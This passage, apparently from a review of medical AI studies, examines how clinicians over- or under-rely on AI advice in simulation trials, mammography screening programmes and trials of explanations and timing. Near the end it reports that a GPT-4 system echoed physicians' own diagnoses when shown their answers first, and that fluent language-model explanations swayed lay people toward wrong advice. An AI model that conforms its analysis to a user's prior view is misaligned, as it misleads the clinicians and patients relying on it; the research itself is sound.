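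Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that they deliberately chose extreme errors to find a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice. Physicians would probably accept a dose that is 30% too high more often. The 29% is an imprecise measure of under-reliance. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, and the physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so some of them simply disagreed with a reasonable recommendation. Others may have objected to any machine that gives drugs without asking.

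Even so, the 29% would matter on a real ward. If an AI made 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and about 287 of the safe ones, so fewer than 3% of their interventions would prevent harm.

Physicians could also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it, for example by rejecting an absurd dose but then prescribing more than before. On a 0-to-1 scale of reliance like the one in the pathology experiment, the influence of safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, because the unsafe doses were much further from the physicians' initial doses. Advice influenced the pathologists' tumour cell estimates in the same way.

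In one of each physician's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse tested a different kind of pressure by making up to three scripted attempts to reverse the physician's decision about whether to stop the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians held to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped an unsafe recommendation but then agreed to let it proceed. Two people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a vignette trial, which has no nurse, would not have tested for it.

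Nineteen of the physicians also had usable eye-tracking data. They made 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, which suggests they noticed something odd. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommended doses rather than the explanations, and physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that there was no clear sign that the explanations protected physicians from bad advice. The explanations for a given patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely would not have exposed the error.

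Physicians followed wrong advice much less often in the intensive-care simulation than in the virtual consultations, but the study conditions could explain this without intensive-care doctors being better reviewers. The physicians committed to a dose before seeing the one the AI recommended, and the AI's errors were glaring. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop the AI's dose, which prompted them to look for a reason to do so. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients.

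### Building a simulation trial

A virtual patient needs the details of the case but must not reveal the diagnosis. Cusacovich and colleagues instructed theirs to answer only what the physician asked and never to name a diagnosis or offer clinical reasoning. Afterwards they audited the transcripts for leaked diagnoses, excessive helpfulness, awkward conversation and badly reported examinations. They flagged 16 of the 260 consultations, and the AI's benefit was about the same after excluding those consultations, at 13.2 points. Researchers should also run this kind of audit during a pilot, while they can still correct the virtual patient.

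Virtual patients that follow their instructions may still not behave like real patients, who forget, ramble and play down symptoms. The virtual patients and the AI assistant also ran on versions of the same model, GPT-4o. The patients may therefore have described illnesses in terms that the assistant could easily recognize, which would make it look better than it would with real people. Researchers could check this by using a different model for the patients, or by having actors play some of the same cases, and comparing the AI's accuracy.

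The clinicians, however, have to be real. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) replaces the psychologist with software too, which accepts or overrides an AI's diagnoses according to preset probabilities. Across 480,000 simulated decisions, adding a confirmation step to the screen raised acceptance by 23%. Similarly, *AI-supported clinical decision-making* (Hofmann, 2026) gave 27 software agents different levels of competence, certainty and trust. Such programs can reveal a broken button or show what would happen if clinicians trusted an AI to a given degree. They cannot measure how much clinicians do trust it, because the programmer sets the level of trust or the probability of acceptance in advance.

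Researchers need to test wrong suggestions before the trial to confirm that experts consider them wrong and that a competent clinician could still believe them, since researchers learn very little from implausible errors. The Imperial team tried its scenarios on doctors who did not take part in the experiment, and those doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The team also wrote two versions of every case, which allows different clinicians to see the same patient with good or bad advice.

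A judge must then decide whether an answer such as "chest infection" counts as a correct diagnosis of pneumonia, and a judge who knows that the physician had help from an AI may be more lenient or harsher. In the Madrid study, three family physicians judged every diagnosis without knowing which study condition it came from, and they settled disagreements by majority. Their agreement was high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the judges also saw the AI's suggestions, so a physician who copied an unusual phrase from them would reveal that the AI had been available. Rewriting all diagnoses in standard terms before judging would prevent this.

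Workload is harder to simulate well. Neither the Madrid nor the Imperial physicians had to hurry, and each saw one patient at a time. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the prescribing simulation with 120 medical students, did interrupt participants and found no significant effect on automation bias. But the interruption came only when a student opened the drug reference, so the researchers excluded students who never opened it from that comparison. They excluded 36 of the 120 when there was no software support, but only 4 when the alerts were wrong. Interrupting everyone at a set time would also include careless students who never check the reference.

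*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* did not involve AI, but it simulated a busy ward more fully. Each participant looked after three patients in separate rooms, starting with a routine task to get used to the setting. Monitors then began to show critically low blood pressure, one patient after another, while the patients showed signs to the contrary. A trial of AI advice could use the same arrangement, so that checking a suggestion about one patient would take the clinician away from another, as it does in a hospital.

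Simulation trials should measure what clinicians do as well as what they diagnose. The prescribing simulation measured prescriptions. When the software failed to warn of a dangerous drug, students prescribed it in 78% of scenarios, compared with 49% when they had no software. After a false alarm, they left out a safe and necessary drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without software. Recording tests, treatments and requests for help alongside the diagnosis would show whether an error reaches the patient, because a family doctor who puts the wrong disease first does little harm if they order the test that reveals the right one.

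Being observed can change these actions. In simulated handovers between the operating room and intensive care, trainees changed their language when they knew that an AI system was recording, according to *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*. Clinicians who know that researchers are counting their mistakes may likewise check an AI more carefully than they would in ordinary work. Recording both conditions in the same way keeps the comparison fair, but the measured error rates may still be too low.

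Finally, researchers who plant errors owe participants an explanation. The Imperial team told every physician afterwards that the AI had been fictitious, so that its dangerous advice would not affect their view of real systems. Students who have seen a false drug warning need to hear that the drug was safe, or they may carry the mistake into practice. The debriefing should come after the last case, and researchers should first ask whether participants suspected anything, as one of the six radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study did. Trials with planted errors also have more reason than others to limit contact between participants, who could reveal the deception to colleagues who have yet to take part. The Madrid study, which planted no errors, limited such contact by accepting only one physician per clinic.

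## Evidence from AI in routine clinical use

Radiologists read mammograms differently in an experiment than in routine screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists who read them in routine screening flagged 34%, and those who read them later in an experiment, without AI, flagged 59%. The radiologists in the experiment caught more of the cancers (84% compared with 64%) but also flagged a third of the healthy women, compared with 4% in routine screening.

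Data from routine use avoid this distortion, but hospital records seldom show what a clinician would have decided without the AI. If a woman goes home without further tests, it may also take years to learn whether she had cancer.

### Older detection software in US mammography

US hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography before anyone knew how it affected ordinary practice. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

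Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado began using CAD. Afterwards, the share of women they recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, biopsies rose by about 20%, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, so chance could explain that rise. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after). Radiologists seem to have made commission errors by acting on many false marks.

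A follow-up analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarized in NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller effect. At the 25 centres that used CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues then studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with the software. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

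Some of the radiologists may have been better than others, so the researchers also looked at the 107 who had read both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). This would happen if radiologists relied too heavily on the absence of CAD marks, and it agrees with the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues.

But the result is fragile because the 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include roughly 230 cancers, or about two per radiologist. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and they note that radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases.

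Neither dataset can separate weak software from poor use of it, because the records show whether CAD was in use but not where it placed its marks. If a radiologist missed a cancer that the software had marked, the radiologist under-relied on CAD. If the software had not marked the cancer, the radiologist may have over-relied on the lack of a mark, or might have missed the cancer even without CAD. All three cases lower sensitivity by the same amount.

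Weak software can also lead radiologists to use it poorly. Lehman and colleagues calculate that CAD would at best reveal one additional cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who learned to ignore the marks would be right almost every time, but would also ignore the mark on the additional cancer.

### A Swedish panel and the AI's flags

In much of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and a panel discusses the ones that either of them flags. The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden added an AI system as another reader. Of 54,991 women, 5,480 went to the panel, which recalled 1,348. The trial recorded who had flagged each woman, so Karin Dembrower and colleagues were able to publish a comparison in 2025 of how the panel treated flags from the AI and from radiologists. The percentages in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust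 mammography AI software?*, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Who flagged the woman | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

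The panel recalled 86 of the 1,886 women flagged only by the AI and 263 of the 1,858 flagged only by one radiologist. It found about 19 cancers in the first group and 9 in the second. The panel therefore recalled women in the AI group about a third as often, but found about twice as many cancers per woman flagged. One of the cancers that only the AI flagged was a 9-millimetre invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node.

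Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists relied on the AI less than on each other, which could hide some of its benefit. The 22% yield in the AI's group is weaker support for this than it looks, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious women will find cancer in a high share of them, whoever flagged them. If the panel had recalled the AI's group as often as the radiologists' group, it would have recalled about 180 more women. Those extra recalls would have revealed about 40 more cancers if their yield was also 22%, but none if the panel had already recalled every woman with cancer.

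The number of cancers among the 1,800 AI-flagged women who were not recalled is unknown. If there were two, the panel caught 19 of 21 cancers, but if there were 30, it caught 19 of 49. To find out, researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. That analysis was still pending in March 2025.

Even then, a count of missed cancers would need a benchmark. The women recalled on one radiologist's flag had an average cancer risk of 3.4%, so the panel must have recalled some whose risk was no higher than that. A panel that treated both kinds of flag alike would also recall AI-flagged women at that level of risk. Researchers could sort the 1,800 women by AI score and check whether any sizeable group had a cancer rate well above 3.4%. If one did, the panel gave the AI too little weight.

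The rows with two flags are harder to explain unless the panel underweighted the AI's flags. Replacing one of two radiologists' flags with the AI's lowered the chance of recall by a third, from 57.2% to 38.6%, while the number of cancers found per woman flagged rose almost sevenfold. This fits the experimental estimates that radiologists give AI predictions less weight than their own judgment. But Dembrower and colleagues point out that cancers flagged by the AI may show less obvious signs. When two radiologists flag a mammogram, the panel can usually see something to discuss, even if it proves harmless. The panel may therefore have recalled fewer women when the AI replaced a radiologist because there was less to see on their mammograms.

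### Following up the women a panel did not recall

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) has the follow-up that ScreenTrustCAD lacked. It is a reader study on routine cases and did not affect anyone's care. The researchers selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analyzed data from 45,602 of them. They paired the original first reader's decision with either the original second reader's decision or a Google AI system's. Several of the authors work at Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the centres' rules would have sent to arbitration.

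The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 39 months, including cancers found at the original screening, interval cancers, and cancers found at the next screening three years later. The counts below come from the study's percentages. "Before" means at least one of the two readers had flagged the woman.

| Cancers | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after arbitration | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after arbitration |
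|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

With the AI as second reader, the two readers together flagged 70 more cancers, but after arbitration the gain fell to nine, which could be due to chance. Studies that stop before arbitration can therefore overstate the benefit. A companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reports that an AI second reader raised cancer detection by 18% to 20%, but that calculation excludes arbitration.

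The arbitrators also sorted the AI's recalls fairly well. The AI had recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 of those recalls, along with 93 recalls of women who did have cancer. About 4% of the women whose AI recall they overruled had cancer, compared with 20% of the women who were recalled in the AI arm. Accepting all of the AI's recalls would have meant about 25 more false alarms for each additional cancer detected.

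The length of follow-up determines how many of the 93 cancers count as under-reliance. The original screening had found 13 of them, another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. A study with no follow-up would have counted 13 mistakes, and one that waited only for interval cancers would have counted 41. Some of the 52 may have been invisible, or not yet present, when the AI flagged the woman.

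In some cases the AI was also right that a woman had cancer but wrong about where it was. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who cleared one of these women after seeing healthy tissue at the mark had judged the mark correctly. For another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest cases of under-reliance. For the rest of the 84, it had marked a cancer but had also marked healthy tissue or missed a second cancer.

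The arbitrators could see earlier mammograms, which the AI could not use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. An area that has looked the same for three years is less worrying than a new one, so a reader can have a good reason to overrule the AI and still be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that some readers may have overruled the AI partly because they knew it did not use earlier images.

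The arm with two human readers gives a rough test of whether the arbitrators distrusted the AI in particular. They upheld the flags on 21 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that human readers had flagged (41%), and on 31 of the 124 flagged by a human reader or the AI (25%). Distrust could explain the lower rate, but so could misplaced marks, since the AI marked the wrong place in almost half of the later-diagnosed cancers it recalled. Panels also dismiss many correct human flags. In a Swiss programme, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that radiologists had noticed and discussed an abnormality at the previous screening in 26.1% of interval cancers, but had sent only about half of those women for further tests.

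The study also contains slight evidence of possible over-reliance on the AI. Arbitrators in the AI arm dismissed 117 cancers, 93 of which the AI had flagged. The first reader had flagged the other 24, but the AI had not. The lack of an AI flag may have persuaded some arbitrators to clear these women, but they might have done so anyway.

Some studies cannot detect cancers that the AI flagged and clinicians dismissed, because of how they define a correct answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study, counted a case as negative if no cancer was found or if the panel recommended no further tests. Under that rule, a correct AI flag that the panel wrongly dismissed counts as a false positive.

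### Alerts that differ in how often they are right

Two other screening programmes have recorded what happened to AI alerts in live use. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI sent cases for an additional human review. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that alerts radiologists when they are about to pass a mammogram the AI rates as highly suspicious. The table compares these alerts with the AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD.

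| Programme | Share of examinations with such an alert | Alerts that led to recall | Cancers found per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 12.4% | 4.1% | 8 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 3.4% | 4.6% | 10 |
| German safety net | 0.9% | 24.2% | 91 |

German radiologists acted on alerts five to six times as often as British and Swedish radiologists. They may trust AI more, but their alerts were also rarer and led to far more cancer diagnoses. A low recall rate on AI flags is therefore weak evidence about radiologists' attitudes unless one also knows how selective the flags were.

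GEMINI also simulated a stricter setting, which would have sent 896 cases for additional review instead of 1,345 and still flagged 10 of the 11 additional cancers. Reviewers found only one cancer among the 449 cases this setting left out, so they had good reason to dismiss nearly all of them.

The reviewers in GEMINI read about 90% of the flagged cases at least as fast as a routine mammogram. The paper takes this as a sign that they could critically assess and quickly override the AI, but reviewers who had stopped taking the alerts seriously would also be quick. The cancer rate among women recalled after the additional review supports the paper's interpretation, since it was 20%, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. However, as in Sweden, that figure covers only the women whom reviewers chose to recall.

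In the German data, radiologists also overrode the AI in the other direction, sending 8,032 examinations that it had tagged as normal to the panel. The panel recalled 1,905 of these women, 20 of whom had cancer. The radiologists were therefore not accepting the AI's normal tags automatically, but the many they did accept could include cancers they would have caught alone. A comparison with German examinations read without the AI would not show whether they did, because the two groups differed from the start. The AI tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the group read with it and 53.3% in the control group, a difference the paper attributes to a bias in reading behaviour.

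### A good result for the whole programme

Random assignment removes that problem. In the standard arm of the Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the radiologists could see the AI's marks. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

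The trial's 2026 results added interval cancers, which a programme counts to learn what it missed. Women in the AI arm had 12% fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than standard reading. Sensitivity was higher with AI support, at 80.5%, and specificity was the same in both arms. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had already found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both arms. The rate would have been higher in the AI arm if radiologists had accepted the AI's false marks wholesale.

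This is strong evidence for the workflow as a whole, but it does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers. The programme's sensitivity then depends on how many marked cancers the radiologists recall and how many unmarked ones they catch:

- Radiologists who recall 85% of marked cancers and catch 40% of unmarked ones: 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 40% = 80.5%.
- Radiologists who recall 89% of marked cancers and catch 4% of unmarked ones: 0.90 × 89% + 0.10 × 4% = 80.5%.

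These percentages are invented, except for the total. If the radiologists could have caught half of the unmarked cancers without the AI, it caused the first group to miss only a few of those and the second group to miss nearly all of them. Both groups would appear equally successful in the trial's results.

Some of MASAI's benefit may also have come from the AI directing the second reading to high-risk mammograms, which could have helped even if the radiologists ignored everything the AI showed them.

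In an older trial, reported in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women in England to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. One reader with CAD found virtually as many cancers as two readers. In the US data, radiologists found no more cancers with CAD than without it. Both results can be true, since the English trial tested whether CAD could replace a second reader, not whether it improved on a single reader working without it.

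Researchers could learn more about reliance from the records of a trial like MASAI by checking whether the AI had marked each interval cancer at screening. Cancers that the AI marked but radiologists passed would indicate under-reliance. To measure over-reliance, researchers could run the AI on the standard arm's mammograms without having shown anyone the output, as the researchers in Madrid did with their simulated consultations. If radiologists in the standard arm caught a larger share of the cancers that the AI left unmarked than radiologists in the AI arm did, the difference would estimate the share missed because the AI had not marked them. The difference could also partly reflect how many radiologists read each mammogram, which varied between the arms.

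### What radiologists report about an AI they use

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, collected anonymous survey responses from 65 radiologists in a US network that reads scans remotely. All of them had access to a commercial AI system that marks possible bleeding on head CT scans.

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
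|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my initial impression | 3.1% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I scrutinize a scan less thoroughly if the AI labels it negative | 6.2% |

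The gap between the first two answers may overstate how much radiologists under-rely on the AI. An AI that they trust only when it agrees with them could never correct a mistake, but the 96.9% who did not report trusting the AI in a conflict include everyone who answered "neutral". The question also leaves unclear how confident the radiologist was and what "trust" would involve. A radiologist can distrust an alert and still take a second look at the scan, which may be all that is needed.

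Clinicians can also be right to distrust an AI when it disagrees with them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, and a radiologist spots 48 of these and correctly clears the other 950 patients. An AI that falsely flags 8% of scans without bleeding will disagree with the radiologist on 76 of them. Even if it also flags both of the missed bleeds, it will be right in only 2 of 78 disagreements. The radiologist would be correct to say that the AI is usually wrong when they disagree, but the reason to use it is to catch the two bleeds the radiologist missed.

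The 6.2% is probably an even poorer guide to behaviour. Few professionals would admit to careless reading, and those whose attention drifts may not notice. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating the answer as a measure of complacency. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment might also have denied that they were checking less. Stated distrust can also be a poor guide to behaviour, as it was in the trial by Gaube and colleagues.

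Surveys are better at showing what users find difficult and suggesting causes to test. Nearly a third of these radiologists said that frequent false alarms made them doubt their own decisions, which is a different problem from learning to ignore the AI. A similar share felt legally exposed when they overrode it, which gives some support to Bernstein and colleagues' suggestion that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI on the record. However, this does not prove that anyone changed a diagnosis.

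Survey comments can also prevent misinterpretation of hospital records. Seven of the 65 radiologists wrote that the AI's result sometimes arrived late or was unavailable when they interpreted the scan. A hospital that compared AI results with final reports would count some of those scans as rejections of the AI, even though the radiologist had finished the report before the result appeared.

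## Trials of ways to correct reliance

Researchers have tried to correct how much clinicians rely on AI by explaining its advice, changing when clinicians see it, attaching warnings, hiding doubtful advice and training clinicians. They should judge every remedy by whether clinicians follow wrong advice less often without also following right advice less often.

A stern warning can easily fail that test. The mixed clinician in the earlier example went from 70 right answers to 78 because the AI's advice corrected 12 mistakes and caused 4. Suppose a warning makes this clinician half as likely to switch, whether the advice is right or wrong. Over-reliance falls from 40% to 20%, but the final score also falls, from 78 to 74, because the clinician loses six corrections and avoids only two mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, which few of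 them do.

### Boxes, example images and heatmaps

Prinster, Yi and colleagues did report them separately, in a 2024 experiment in the journal *Radiology*. They reused the eight chest X-ray cases from Gaube and colleagues' trial and again gave each physician six right suggestions and two wrong ones. They told the 220 US physicians, three-quarters of them residents, that the advice came from an AI. Half of the experiment used local explanations (boxes around the suspicious areas), and the other half used global explanations (the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested disease).

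| | Boxes (local) | Example image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes helped physicians use correct advice. About three-fifths of that benefit came from two of the eight cases, a rib fracture and a hiatus hernia. A fracture is easy to overlook until someone points to it, so the boxes may have helped mainly by showing physicians where to look.

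Neither explanation protected physicians from wrong advice. The 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the counts are compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 points to raising it by about 6. Overall, physicians with boxes were right about 76% of the time, and they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion.

Prinster and colleagues also found that physicians agreed with the advice faster when it came with boxes, even when the advice was wrong. They describe this as reliance without verification. They could be right, but physicians may also have been faster because a box is quicker to check than a second X-ray. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

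*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compares radiologists whose AI explained its output with radiologists whose AI did not. Both groups looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from correctly clearing more healthy patients, which raised specificity from about 68% to 77%. Radiologists may have rejected more of the AI's false alarms or accepted more of its correct all-clears, but an average over all 50 images does not separate these effects.

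The most encouraging result for heatmaps comes from a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology*, which AuntMinnieEurope covered in *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and then with the category and a heatmap, with at least a month between readings. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the readers.

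When the AI's suggestion came first, readers followed 65 of 180 wrong suggestions (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When readers gave their own answer first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

The other half of the test is accuracy on the unaltered cases, which AuntMinnieEurope reports was 86.2% when radiologists read alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. The readers clearly still got some benefit from the AI. But the article does not give their accuracy with the AI but without heatmaps, which is the relevant comparison. If that figure was, say, 92%, the heatmaps made readers more skeptical of everything.

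The heatmap result calls for caution for two further reasons. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. The researchers also altered the suggested category, but heatmaps are generated from the model's own calculations. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a reader could have seen an alarming category beside an unremarkable heatmap. An error made by the model itself would give no such clue, because the category and the heatmap would come from the same mistake. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, where the models themselves were biased, heatmaps recovered only a small and statistically insignificant part of the lost accuracy.

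### Explanations in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which seem easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

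| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

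Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the AI's correct diagnoses more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the AI's errors, but the table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five.

The group shown step-by-step reasoning also had better advice to follow. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI was right. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although this also removed the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

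The list of five diagnoses did worst, which is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. The comparison is rough because the AI was wrong on seven cases in this format and only four in the step-by-step format, and radiologists may have misdiagnosed some of the extra cases even without the AI.

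Fluent explanations can do more harm to people who cannot check them. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, on images of skin disease. The AI gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation from a language model (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses.

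Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Both were the largest effects of any format. The explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI, so by these figures they raise accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34).

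The primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. They did best when the AI gave only a prediction, and the language model's explanations helped them least. Zewe quotes Xu as suggesting that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

The different tasks could also have contributed. A clinician listing several diagnoses can include the AI's wrong answer and still keep the right one, which is impossible when answering yes or no. The medical students had the same task as the physicians, so a difference in task can't explain why the students deferred more to wrong advice. Experience in practice therefore seems to matter, at least for conditions that primary care physicians see regularly.

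### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Many researchers recommend that clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This makes reliance easier to measure but does not necessarily improve it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this approach with 70 US physicians, using the customized GPT-4 system described earlier. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis from the start, and 43 gave their own answers first.

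The AI-first group scored 85%, and the other group improved from 75% to 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. After adjustment, the AI-first group's final score was 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis did not improve the final result and may have made it worse. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI-first physicians anchored on the AI's analysis, but the trial did not measure this. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician could have scored well by copying it. Because the trial planted no errors in the AI's output, a group that deferred to it more could easily have scored higher.

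The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis provide a little evidence of harm. After they saw it, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. Some of those 12 may be cases of over-reliance, and sorting them by whether the AI's advice was right would show how many.

The evidence that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers is much clearer. Everett and colleagues compared 29 AI analyses from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 analyses (3%) when it had not received the physician's answers, and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it had. This is a large difference, although the researchers made the comparison after noticing the pattern, and it covered only two of the six vignettes.

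The trial therefore changed both the timing and the content of the advice, since physicians who answered first saw it later and it leaned towards their own opinion. A hospital could avoid the second problem by having the AI analyze the case before the physician enters an answer, and showing the result only once the answer is final.

Other studies disagree about how much the order matters. Xu and colleagues found that people deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. Even physicians did so, particularly when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. In Pesapane and colleagues' mammography study, the order made almost no difference, with 65 errors when the AI came first and 61 when the reader did. The second figure is especially discouraging because it counts only cases in which readers gave up a correct answer they had already committed to.

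Less deference is also an improvement only if doctors still follow correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia may be less likely to accept any other diagnosis, whether it is wrong or right.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

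Another approach is to change what clinicians know about the advice. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists made slightly fewer false-positive decisions when told that the AI's result would be deleted. Knowing this doesn't help them tell good advice from bad, but a warning about a particular case might.

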